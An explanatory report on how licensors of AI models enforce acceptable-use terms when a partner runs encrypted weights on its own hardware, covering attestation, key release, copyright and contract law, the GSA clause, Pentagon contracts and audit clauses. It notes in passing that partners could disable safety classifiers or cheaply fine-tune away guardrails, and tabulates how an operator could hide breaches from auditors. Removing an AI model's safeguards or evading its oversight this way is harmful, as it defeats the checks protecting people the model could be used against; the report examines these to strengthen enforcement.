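# Contractual audit rights and technical enforcement for licensed AI models

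## Licensed models on a partner's hardware

Developers of proprietary AI models have mostly kept them on servers run by themselves or a cloud company, and customers send questions over the internet. Some developers now also license a model to another organisation, which runs it on its own machines. The developer is the licensor, and the company or government that runs the model is the partner. The partner mainly needs the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who can read the weights can run and alter the model.

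Partners want to run licensed models on their own hardware because banks, ministries and hospitals hold data that they are not allowed to send outside. Licensors want to sell to them, but on conditions, which they can enforce by contract or by technical means. The contract sets the licence terms and gives the licensor the right to audit, to terminate and to claim damages. Technically, the licensor can keep the weights encrypted and give the key only to hardware that can show it is running approved software.

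### What a licensor loses when the model leaves its servers

When a model runs on the licensor's own servers, the licensor can control its use without the customer's help. It can log every request, run a safety classifier (a separate model that screens requests or answers for forbidden content), close the customer's account, or replace the model with a new version overnight.

When a licensed model runs on a partner's hardware, requests pass only between the partner's staff and the partner's server, so the licensor learns of them only if the partner shares information about them. If the weights arrived unencrypted, the copy works for as long as the hardware does. The partner could switch off the classifier, retrain the model until it stops refusing, or copy it to a second building, and the licensor would have no way of noticing.

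Losing sight of the requests matters because a licensor often can't judge a request on its own. Since June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this on the grounds that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and an espionage campaign may consist of steps that each look harmless. To find such patterns, someone has to store the traffic and examine it together.

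A partner may refuse to accept the control that a licensor wants to keep over its model, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon). In early 2026 the two disagreed over the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract, as Newsday reported, and designated the company a supply chain risk. In April, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models it has no visibility into them and no "kill switch". Anthropic had good reason to stress this, since the government's complaint was that it might interfere. In September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared that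 Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". A judge in California had found against the Pentagon in a parallel case that summer.

OpenAI, which signed its own agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, avoided the problem by not handing over the model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs and updates the classifiers and keeps security-cleared staff involved, so that it can check for itself whether the department respects the agreed limits. This arrangement lets OpenAI see the traffic, but the document is the company's own account and doesn't show how well a classifier can tell unlawful surveillance from lawful intelligence work.

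### The basic terms

An acceptable-use policy lists the purposes and conduct for which the licensor prohibits use of the model. In 2024, Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compared the policies of 30 developers and found that developers make them binding by writing them into their terms of service or the model's licence. Five of the developers, including Google and OpenAI, restricted surveillance to some extent. Klyman also notes that a large customer may negotiate looser terms in private, so the published policy does not always apply.

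A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts running software, so that the machine's operator cannot read or change it by ordinary means. The computation needs the model's weights in readable form, so encrypting them on disk is not enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the hardware blocks even the operating system from accessing the memory, and disables debugging tools that could expose it. Large models do most of their computation on separate AI chips, so the protection has to cover those too.

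Attestation is hardware-signed evidence of what software started inside a trusted execution environment. It lets a licensor in another country check the machine without taking the operator's word. The licensor still has to trust that the hardware's maker has kept the signing key secret, since anyone with that key could forge the evidence.

A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint of software or settings, which the hardware reports in attestation. Changing one line of the program changes the fingerprint. The checker compares it with a reference value, a measurement that the parties approved in advance. A match shows that the program is the approved one, though that program may still have flaws.

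Key release means handing over the key that decrypts the weights, which happens only after attestation has passed the agreed checks. The key-release authority runs the checking service and holds the keys. It may be the licensor or somebody both sides trust.

### Four ways to deliver a model

Three questions separate the arrangements on offer: who can read the weights, who sees the prompts, and who can stop the model.

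The answer to all three questions is normally the licensor when the model runs on the licensor's own service. This depends on who runs the serving software, not who bills the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Claude through two services that look alike to a buyer. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, with AWS handling logins and billing, while AWS itself operates Amazon Bedrock. A licensor can also choose to give up its ability to read prompts. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian developer Cohere has rebuilt its hosted product so that neither it nor the cloud provider can read customers' data.

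On Bedrock, a cloud reseller's service, AWS runs the model and does most of the monitoring. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for automated checks for breaches of Amazon's use policy and the model developer's. For two of the strongest Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS also keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. It does so because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, though Anthropic itself does not receive the data. If a customer's settings forbid retention, Bedrock blocks the request, but Anthropic can agree to exceptions. The rules on sharing have changed within months. In June 2026 AWS told customers that they had to allow it to share this data with the model's developer. For ordinary traffic, the developer may get only summaries. An older set of Anthropic terms for Bedrock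 mentions figures on the volume of use and notices that somebody had submitted harmful content, without the content itself.

Since 2 December 2026 the reseller's machines can be housed in the customer's own building. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that Claude would run inside customers' data centres for the first time, on equipment called AWS AI Factories, and OpenAI's models are coming to the same equipment. The customer supplies only space, power and cooling, so it is not a partner running a licensed model. AWS installs and operates the machines, which stay linked to an AWS cloud region for management, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Amazon promises that neither the model developers nor AWS has access to customers' content. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, could find no independent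 check of that claim, and no information on who owns the weights in the building or whether the equipment can run without an outside connection. Cornelißen judges that a customer gains privacy but could not carry on if the supplier no longer wanted to serve it. An AI Factory therefore belongs with the cloud reseller on the question of who can stop the model.

The most important arrangement here puts encrypted weights on hardware that the partner controls. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a reference design for it. The weights become readable only after the checks, inside protected memory. The model's developer does not see the inputs or the outputs. The partner can stop the model by cutting the power, and the licensor can refuse to provide the decryption key the next time the model starts. To stop a model that is already running, the licensor needs another mechanism, such as a key lease,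 which lets the partner hold the key for a fixed time. When that time ends, the partner must renew the lease or the model must stop.

It is harder to tell how far this has got in practice. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell, SpaceXAI and the voice-AI company Deepgram among the firms that use its technology to protect proprietary models on customers' premises, but this is a vendor's page of success stories. Common standards are at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that when the company OPAQUE released an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware in September 2026, its public demonstration used synthetic evidence, not real chips. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the protection also does not cover physical attacks on the machine or side channels, which are leaks through things like timing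 or power draw.

A developer that makes its weights openly downloadable gives up all three powers. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's comparison released their main models this way, many with an acceptable-use policy. Klyman thinks such a policy may still deter law-abiding users, who are the majority, but saw few people whose job is to enforce it.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who sees the prompts | Who can stop the model |
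|---|---|---|---|
| Licensor's own service | Licensor | Licensor, unless it has shut itself out | Licensor |
| Cloud reseller | Licensor, and the reseller unless its hardware prevents it | Reseller, where it retains or reviews them; the licensor gets summaries at most | Reseller directly; licensor through its agreement with the reseller |
| Encrypted weights on a partner's hardware | Licensor only, while the protection holds | Partner | Partner by switching off; licensor by refusing or not renewing the key |
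| Openly downloadable weights | Anyone | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

NVIDIA, which sells the chips, draws a similar comparison and concludes that its design protects both the developer's model and the customer's data. That seems fair as far as secrecy goes. But the comparison leaves out how the customer uses the model, which is nearly all that an acceptable-use policy covers.

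### Configuration terms and use terms

The conditions in a licence are of two kinds. Configuration terms cover where the model runs and with what hardware, software and settings. Use terms cover who uses the model, for what purpose, and what happens to its outputs.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon has both a configuration term and a use term. The configuration term requires the model to run only in the cloud, never on a device in the field. The use term bans "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals." OpenAI also relies on the configuration term to limit use. It argues that a cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need the model on board. However, a weapon with a reliable data link might not need the model on board. The approach is still sensible for a licensor to try, because configuration is much easier to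 check than purpose.

Terms about the software are easier to enforce than terms about its use because attestation checks the state of a machine. A measurement can show that the approved software started with the approved settings, but it is the same whether the next user is a network engineer or a stalker. NVIDIA divides responsibilities in the same way. The model's developer defines the approved software and the conditions for releasing the key, while the customer decides who the approved users are, what data goes in, where the answers go, and how long the logs are kept. The customer therefore controls nearly everything that a use term covers.

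### The telecom licence

An invented example will make the comparison concrete. Neither the companies nor the contract exist. An AI lab licenses the encrypted weights of its model to a telecom operator for $10 million a year, to run in the operator's own data centre. The operator accepts four duties:

1. It must run only approved serving software, with the safety classifier switched on.
2. It must not use the model to track individuals without a court order.
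3. It must not resell access to outside companies.
4. It must keep usage records for a year.

The lab is the licensor, and its partner is a telecom operator that runs the model on its own hardware. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* separates the data owner from the machine operator, but here the telecom operator is both, so nobody at the data centre is independent of the business that wants the model's answers. The lab and the telecom operator would have to agree on who acts as key-release authority, because the telecom operator would be checking itself if it took that role.

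The first duty is a configuration term. The second is a use term, and an awkward one. For example, an analyst at the operator might ask the model to reconstruct a subscriber's movements over the past month from the phone masts that the handset connected to. The licence allows this only with a court order. The software, the prompt and the answer can be the same with or without the order, and the only difference is whether the legal department has it on file. The ban on resale is also a use term, because a request from an outside company looks like any other once it has come through the operator's own systems.

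Configuration determines whether the approved software writes a log, but whether that log still exists, complete and unedited, months later depends on what the operator's staff do with their own disks.

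## What a licence can forbid, and whether a court would enforce it

Attestation can't stop the telecom operator from tracking a subscriber or reselling access, so the lab has to rely on its licence to forbid both and on a court being willing to enforce it. A ban is easy to write but may be harder to enforce, because US law is unsettled on what a developer owns in a set of weights. A large enough customer may also get the ban removed before signing.

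### How licences word their restrictions

Most use restrictions are lists of forbidden purposes. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator with downloadable weights, prohibits uses that would "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", among other harms. This wording covers a lot of conduct and leaves a court to decide what counts as harassment. The telecom operator's ban on tracking is easier to apply, because it depends on whether a court order exists for that subscriber.

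These lists often forbid uses that the developer's own safeguards don't block. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley found that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' terms prohibited such use.

The list of banned uses usually sits in a separate acceptable-use policy, which the licence incorporates by reference, making it part of the contract. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models works this way. If the developer can update the policy, it can ban a new kind of fraud for all its customers at once. A customer may object, since the developer could later forbid the use for which the customer licensed the model. One compromise is to fix the policy as of signing and let the developer add bans only for a few named dangers, after giving notice.

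OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon shows why dates matter when a contract refers to other documents. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. But in the clauses the company published, only a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons is cited by the date of a particular version, 25 January 2023. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is cited by its year of enactment, 1978, and Congress has amended it many times since. The term on autonomous weapons applies wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", with no date. A court might still side with OpenAI, but a licensor that wants to freeze the rules would do better to date each one.

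A licence binds only those who agree to it, so licensors require their partners to pass its duties on. Google's 2024 terms for its downloadable Gemma models allow a company to distribute copies only if it writes Google's use restrictions into its own agreements. When a partner keeps the model in one building, the definition of a user matters more. In July 2026 the Intellectual Property Owners Association published *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, a set of template clauses by Bridge, Costales and colleagues for companies that buy AI. It defines an authorised user as any employee, contractor or agent whom the customer authorises. Under that definition, the telecom operator could sign up an outside company as a contractor and give it access, which would greatly weaken the ban on resale. The lab would want to limit access to people doing the operator's own work.

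Licences ban modification because a small change to a model can undo its safety training. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which less than a dollar of fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples) removed the guardrails from a version of ChatGPT. In another, researchers got the same result by removing three percent of a model's weights. California's AI Transparency Act makes a ban on one kind of modification compulsory. Developers must put a hidden marker in AI-generated content and require licensees by contract to keep that function working. A developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the function, but a licensor that can't see what happens on the partner's premises may never find out.

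Customers often expect to modify the model. Bridge and colleagues treat retraining on the customer's data as an ordinary service, and under their draft the customer owns the resulting customisations. A lab that wants to ban modification outright will therefore have to argue for it. It could instead offer to do the fine-tuning itself, or to test each modified version before approving it.

The toolkit rightly deals with on-premises deployment separately from hosted services. A hosted customer never holds the weights, so its contract doesn't need to say how many copies it may keep. An on-premises licence has to name the site and the machines, limit backups, forbid anyone from extracting the weights, and specify what the partner must delete when the licence ends. Most of these are configuration terms, which are the terms copyright law is best suited to support.

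### Conditions and promises

A copyright licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe copyright, such as copying a program. Some of its terms, called conditions, limit that permission. A licensee that goes beyond a condition is acting without permission, so the owner can sue for infringement. Other terms, called covenants, are separate promises. A licensee that breaks one still has its permission, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract. The remedies for infringement are generally stronger than those for breach of contract.

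Two American appeal cases show how courts distinguish licence conditions from contractual promises. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project that wrote software for controlling model trains. Anyone could copy and change the software free of charge, provided that they kept the authors' names and marked their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from the project without doing so. The lower court saw this as a breach of contract at most, but the Federal Circuit held that the terms were conditions, because the licence used the words "provided that" and its terms governed copying and modification, which copyright reserves to the owner.

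*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) reached the opposite result on the point that matters most for an acceptable-use policy, which is whether breaking a use restriction infringes copyright. MDY sold Glider, a bot that played Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft while its owner was away. Blizzard's terms of use banned bots, and it argued that players who used one infringed its copyright by copying the game into their computer's memory without permission. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work, and that the ban on bots was not. The judges were concerned that software companies could otherwise turn any conduct they disliked into infringement by forbidding it in the licence.

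The ban on tracking subscribers resembles the ban on bots, because an analyst who tracks someone without a court order copies nothing extra. A court that followed MDY would probably treat the ban as a promise, and writing "provided that" in front of it would not help much. The Ninth Circuit's view is important for this industry because the circuit covers California, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have their headquarters.

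Copyright gives the owner control over adaptations and copies, so the lab could reasonably hope to enforce limits on altering the serving software or installing a second copy in another building as conditions of the licence. The legal distinction between conditions and promises therefore roughly matches the distinction between configuration terms and use terms. Copyright helps the lab most with the terms it can also enforce by technical means, and least with those that attestation can't check.

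Even when both sides have skilled lawyers, a contract can leave unclear whether a term limits the licence or is a separate promise. Sun Microsystems licensed its Java technology to Microsoft on terms that required Microsoft's version to stay compatible with Sun's. Sun later sued and won an early court order against Microsoft. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit set the order aside because the lower court had not first decided which kind of term the compatibility requirements were. A lab can reduce this risk by labelling each term, although MDY suggests that a label won't make a term enforceable under copyright law if the term has no link to copyright.

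### Henderson and Lemley's argument

Conditions are useful only if copyright protects the weights, and Henderson and Lemley think weights are probably not copyrightable. Without copyright, a developer whose terms are broken can't sue for infringement and has to rely on contract law. But federal copyright law may override some contract claims, and many users never made a valid contract. Other statutes offer little help. Henderson and Lemley conclude that restrictions on the public's use of AI may be "built on a house of cards".

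This work is mainly about terms that a developer publishes for everyone who downloads a model or uses a chatbot. The telecom licence, by contrast, is a signed agreement between two companies over weights that the lab keeps secret. This difference greatly affects some steps of the argument and does not affect others.

**Copyright in the weights.** Henderson and Lemley give two reasons to doubt that copyright protects model weights. The first is that US copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the Copyright Office stated that a person must have had "creative control" over a work, and compared someone who prompts an AI system to a client instructing an artist. Henderson and Lemley argue that developers are at least as far removed from the weights as that person is from the system's output. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets billions of numbers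 that nobody picked individually. The second reason is that copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a formula for turning inputs into outputs.

A developer could argue instead that the weights are a kind of database of its training material, but this would be awkward because developers facing copyright suits tend to argue that their models seldom store copies of that material. Other scholars have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights in Canada and the EU. Henderson and Lemley present their view only as likely, and developers' choices in selecting data give a court some basis for disagreeing.

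Secrecy and a signature don't help establish copyright in the weights, because neither affects who wrote them. Henderson and Lemley observe that AI companies mostly do not distribute their code, but in the telecom licence the lab ships the serving software along with the weights. Ordinary program code is copyrightable, so the lab could attach its conditions to the software. This works less well if an AI system wrote much of the code, because the Copyright Office will register only the human contribution to a mixed work.

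In the United States, state law governs contracts, but federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are too similar to copyright claims, a rule called preemption. If federal law leaves model weights free for anyone to copy, a contract that forbids copying them would create something like a private copyright. Courts in some parts of the country enforce such terms and courts in others refuse to, so the result may depend on where the lab sues.

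Preemption is a much smaller threat to the ban on tracking. Copyright law has nothing to do with locating phone users, so a court has little reason to treat a claim under the ban as a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley themselves think that responsible-use terms are probably more enforceable than terms that stop customers from building rival models. The promise in the telecom licence most vulnerable to preemption would be the one not to copy the weights, but the lab can also protect the weights through encryption and trade-secret law.

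The telecom operator clearly has a contract with the lab, since it negotiated and signed the terms and pays every year. With a public download, whether a contract exists is a serious question, because the user may never have read or accepted any terms. But a contract binds only the parties to it. If the operator resells access, the lab can bring a contract claim only against the operator, though it may have another kind of claim against the buyer. In MDY, the Ninth Circuit sent back for trial Blizzard's claim that the bot seller had wrongfully interfered with its contracts with players. A company that bought access knowing of the ban on resale could face the same kind of claim.

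Henderson and Lemley expect little help from computer-misuse or anti-circumvention law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, and in the telecom case the computers belong to the operator, so on this point a licensor is worse off than a developer that runs its own service.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. If the weights have no copyright, the Act does not cover a lock that protects only the weights. It could apply if the lock also protects the serving software, and MDY gives some support for this. Blizzard's copyright claim based on its ban on bots failed, but the court held MDY liable under the Act because Glider helped players get past the program that Blizzard used to detect bots. By the same reasoning, an operator that defeated the key-release checks might violate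 the Act even where its misuse of the model would only be a breach of contract. The Act would not cover an analyst who misuses the model without bypassing any lock.

Trade secret protection is the largest difference between the telecom licence and a public download. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if it is valuable because others don't have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Published weights don't qualify, but weights that leave the lab only in encrypted form, under a signed duty of confidentiality, should qualify easily. The Act doesn't require a human author, and because it is federal, the preemption of state law doesn't affect it.

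If the operator's engineers extracted the weights and sold them, the lab would have a strong claim. Misuse by the analyst is a harder case. The Act covers people who use a secret in breach of a duty to limit its use, so the lab could argue that running the model is using the secret, and that it consented only to permitted purposes. The operator would reply that nobody learned any of the weights and that the secret is as safe as before. The operator's reply seems stronger, because the misuse harms the subscriber's privacy and doesn't reduce the value of the secret.

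**The absence of lawsuits.** When Henderson and Lemley published in 2025, developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sued for money or an injunction. Henderson and Lemley find this telling because developers had good opportunities to sue. People had used open image models to make intimate pictures of others without their consent, which the licences almost always forbid. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that did this, but the developers did not, though they are among the largest companies in the world and can afford lawyers.

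This is weaker evidence about negotiated licences, because two companies with a running contract tend to settle in private or go to arbitration, and neither leaves a public ruling. The Anthropic litigation of 2026 does not provide one, since it concerned the government's power to label a supplier a risk, not a customer's breach of licence terms.

Henderson and Lemley advise developers to rely more on technical measures, and legislators to ban harmful uses by statute. That is sound advice for public downloads, but their argument mostly doesn't undermine the telecom licence's central promise, the ban on tracking. An American court would probably treat that ban as a binding contract term. The lab would have more trouble finding out that the operator had broken it and proving the breach.

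### When the customer writes the terms

All of this assumes that the restriction is still in the licence when the parties sign. The US government, the customer whose negotiations are best documented, has tried to rewrite the terms through a standard clause for civilian purchases and through individual contracts at the Pentagon.

The standard clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, appeared in early 2026. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the draft would have let agencies use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Together, these terms would have left very little of an acceptable-use policy, which exists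 mainly to forbid some lawful uses. The law firm discusses the draft against the background of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the same question.

After vendors objected, GSA withdrew the broad licence in its second draft in June, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That draft also dropped the ban on refusals, according to another law firm, Wiley, in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). After more than 75 further comments, GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October.

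The final clause still overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A vendor therefore can't get around the clause by updating its policy after signing. But the override applies only where there is a conflict, so with the broad licence gone, a vendor's ban on a particular use has a fair chance of surviving if the clause doesn't cover that use.

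The clause also requires the vendor to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. The vendor has seven days to report any material change that weakens the model's guardrails (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run its own automated tests of the model and may suspend use at any time. The main duties here fall on the vendor, whereas in the telecom licence they fall on the partner, which has to satisfy the licensor.

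The clause's definition of government usage context could make use terms much harder to enforce. GSA uses the term for records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing out of public view. The clause requires vendors to protect these records, but a licensor would need them to check whether an agency was following an acceptable-use policy. A lab that wanted to inspect them would have to negotiate for that separately.

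Outside experts were mostly relieved by the final text. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that it struck a better balance than the early drafts but left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor". The vendor must make reasonable efforts to have its model put accuracy and objectivity first, and an administration with a political agenda could read that requirement broadly.

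The Pentagon's AI contracts were almost entirely secret until September 2026, when the news site The Intercept published more than 400 pages of documents it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Many of the pages are heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces.

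The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that provides for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". The article also cites a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, in which OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003.

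OpenAI replied that it had never agreed to those words. It said the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, which removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew that confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

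OpenAI's account may well be right, and the Pentagon now supports it. Outsiders can't check it because neither side has released the final text of P00003. The later agreement, which OpenAI signed on 27 February, has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of it. OpenAI did confirm in its reply that the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses.

People disagree about how alarming such a request is. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, took the phrase to mean a model with few safeguards or none. On a milder reading, a military buyer just needs a model that will answer questions about ordinary military work. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. But the phrase sets no limit, so a contract that used it would need to list the requests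 the model should still refuse.

Companies make similar requests in more formal language. The toolkit by Bridge and colleagues lists refusal rate as a service level, along with response time and accuracy, and the same exhibit covers credits and other remedies. If the telecom operator won such a term, the lab might owe it money whenever the safety classifier blocked too many requests, even though the licence would also require the operator to keep the classifier on. The lab would need to exclude from the refusal rate any refusals that its own policy requires.

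OpenAI has published part of its February agreement, which allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Several of the limits that follow repeat existing law, so The Intercept argues that the deal permits whatever the government considers legal. This is a little overstated, because the ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, which the parties added in March, expressly covers personal data bought from commercial sellers, a practice the government might otherwise defend as lawful. The parties also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the system without a new agreement. This limit should be easier to check than the surveillance ban because it depends on who the user is.

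A term that only repeats the law still has some value to a licensor. If tracking a subscriber without a court order is already illegal, the ban in the telecom licence gives the lab its own grounds to act without waiting for a prosecutor.

It is hard to say whether other developers obtained better terms from the Pentagon. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained in a July letter that the department had given virtually no details of the contracts. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the other labs' contracts for classified networks.

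## Audit and inspection rights

The telecom operator has signed a licence that bans resale and tracking without a court order, but the lab can't see whether the operator obeys it. A licensor normally checks compliance through an audit right, a contractual right to inspect the partner's records, systems or premises. Software companies have long used audit rights to catch customers who run more copies than they pay for. An acceptable-use policy is harder to audit because the auditor has to establish what people did with the model and whether they had permission.

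### The parts of an audit clause

NVIDIA's Software License Agreement, which covers the company's confidential-computing products as well as its AI software, contains a fairly typical audit clause. The clause lets NVIDIA or an independent auditor check the customer's records and "compliance with the terms of the Agreement".

NVIDIA doesn't need a reason to begin an audit. A partner might ask for a narrower trigger, such as requiring the lab to show grounds for suspicion first. The lab should refuse, because it never sees the prompts and would rarely have any grounds. It could instead accept a limit on routine audits and keep the right to extra ones when it has specific evidence. NVIDIA limits itself to one audit a year "unless non-compliance was previously found". A separate clause requires NVIDIA and the customer to investigate together if either has reason to believe that one of the customer's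 users is breaking the terms.

The clause has no notice period. An auditor can't easily enter a telecom operator's data centre unannounced, so the two sides would have to agree on a date after the lab had revealed that it wanted an inspection. It is better to settle the notice period before signing.

NVIDIA's customers must keep "complete and accurate information" about their activities under the agreement, for its term and three years afterwards. The period is generous, but the description is so vague that a customer could argue a list of installations and some invoices would satisfy it. The telecom licence should specify the records customers must keep, including prompts, user accounts and changes to the software.

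NVIDIA has two sources of information besides the audit. The reseller that sold the software may tell NVIDIA what it knows about the customer's compliance, and the software may collect usage data to check for breaches of the licence. Neither would help the lab much, because it deals with the operator directly, with no reseller in between, and an operator that wants to keep its data in the building will probably block software that reports to the outside.

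NVIDIA's staff or an independent auditor may conduct the audit, but the clause does not specify who chooses the independent auditor. The telecom operator would be very unlikely to let the lab's employees read its subscribers' data, so it would insist on an independent auditor and would probably want to choose the firm.

NVIDIA pays for an audit, but the customer must reimburse reasonable costs if it underpaid by more than 5% or if the audit reveals a material breach. The telecom operator pays a flat fee of $10 million and has little opportunity to underpay, so only the rule on material breach would matter to the lab.

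Confidentiality terms limit what an auditor may do with the information it sees. Under NVIDIA's agreement, each side may use the other's confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its duties, and may share it with outside auditors who accept similar limits. The duty to protect the information ends five years after its disclosure. That may be long enough for a price list, but records of a subscriber's location need longer protection.

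The clause mainly sets financial consequences for an audit finding. The customer must pay what it owes, with interest of up to 1.5% a month. Other breaches fall under the agreement's general terms, which give the customer 30 days to cure any breach that can be cured. The operator could cure resale by closing the buyer's account, but it can't undo the tracking of a subscriber. The lab would want its clause to include a follow-up audit at the operator's expense and a fixed sanction for breaches that can't be cured.

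### What the operator's records could reveal

The four duties in the telecom licence leave different traces, and the model's own log is only one of the places to look.

| Duty | Records that could reveal a breach | How a breach could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Run approved software with the classifier on | Installation and change records; the classifier's daily count of blocked requests | Staff restore the approved settings before the visit |
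| No tracking without a court order | Prompts about a subscriber; access logs of the location database; the legal department's court orders | Staff delete the prompts, or a court forbids the operator to show an order |
| No resale | Contracts, invoices and bank receipts; user accounts; the volume of requests | The buyer pays an affiliate, or pays for something else on paper |
| Keep usage records for a year | The log, compared with the machines' running time | Staff remove single entries and leave the totals plausible |

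The most reliable evidence comes from people who have no reason to alter it. A bank keeps a record of a payment, and a court keeps a copy of its orders. The team that runs the operator's location database may be separate from the analysts who use the model. If an analyst fetched a subscriber's phone-mast records and fed them to the model, that team may still have a record of the lookup after the analyst has deleted the prompt.

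Finding unlawful requests in a large log depends on how well the auditor can narrow the search. Suppose the log holds 100,000 prompts, of which 50 are tracking requests without a court order. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a 40% chance of including one of them. If the auditor instead samples 1,000 of the 5,000 prompts that concern a subscriber's location, the sample will almost certainly include several. To identify them, the auditor has to ask the legal department for the court order behind each tracking request in the sample. The lab should therefore require the operator to keep its records in a searchable form and to note the court order number beside each tracking request.

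A month's notice of an audit would give the operator time to turn the classifier back on and close the accounts of outside companies, though removing every trace of those companies' payments would be harder. If the operator has to keep records for only a year and routinely deletes older ones, the oldest month of records will also disappear between the lab's letter and the auditor's arrival. The contract could prevent this with one sentence forbidding all deletion from the day of the notice.

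Privacy law and court orders can limit what an operator may show an auditor. The prompts that matter most to the auditor contain information about people who never agreed to an audit. In the European Union, the operator would need a legal basis for showing these prompts to an outsider and could show only what the audit required. American law also restricts what phone companies may disclose about a customer's location. Judges often forbid an operator to reveal that it has received a surveillance order, so the operator may be unable to show the lab the document that would clear it.

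One solution is to replace phone numbers with codes and let the auditor check only whether each coded request has a matching order. The auditor would tell the lab only how many requests had no order. This protects subscribers, but the operator prepares the coded records and could leave some out, so the auditor would need to compare a few with the originals. Software inside the trusted hardware could do some of this checking without showing the prompts to anyone. A secrecy order might prevent even a yes-or-no answer, in which case the lab would have to accept a gap in the audit.

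**Missing logs.** Many customers pay for services that keep no record. OpenAI's zero data retention option excludes customers' content from its abuse-monitoring logs. In August 2026 the company previewed a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). That signal may be enough to stop an attack in progress, but it would give little evidence to an auditor checking months later whether a court had approved a particular request. Short retention periods cause a similar problem. If the telecom operator kept prompts for 30 days, as Anthropic requires for its most capable models, an annual audit would cover about a twelfth of the year.

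### How often a licensor must audit

An audit right may prevent breaches as well as detect them, if the partner expects a breach to cost more than it earns. Let *p* be the chance of an audit in a given year, *d* the chance that the audit finds the breach, *S* the sanction and *G* the partner's gain from a year of breach. The audit right deters the breach if

*p* × *d* × *S* > *G*

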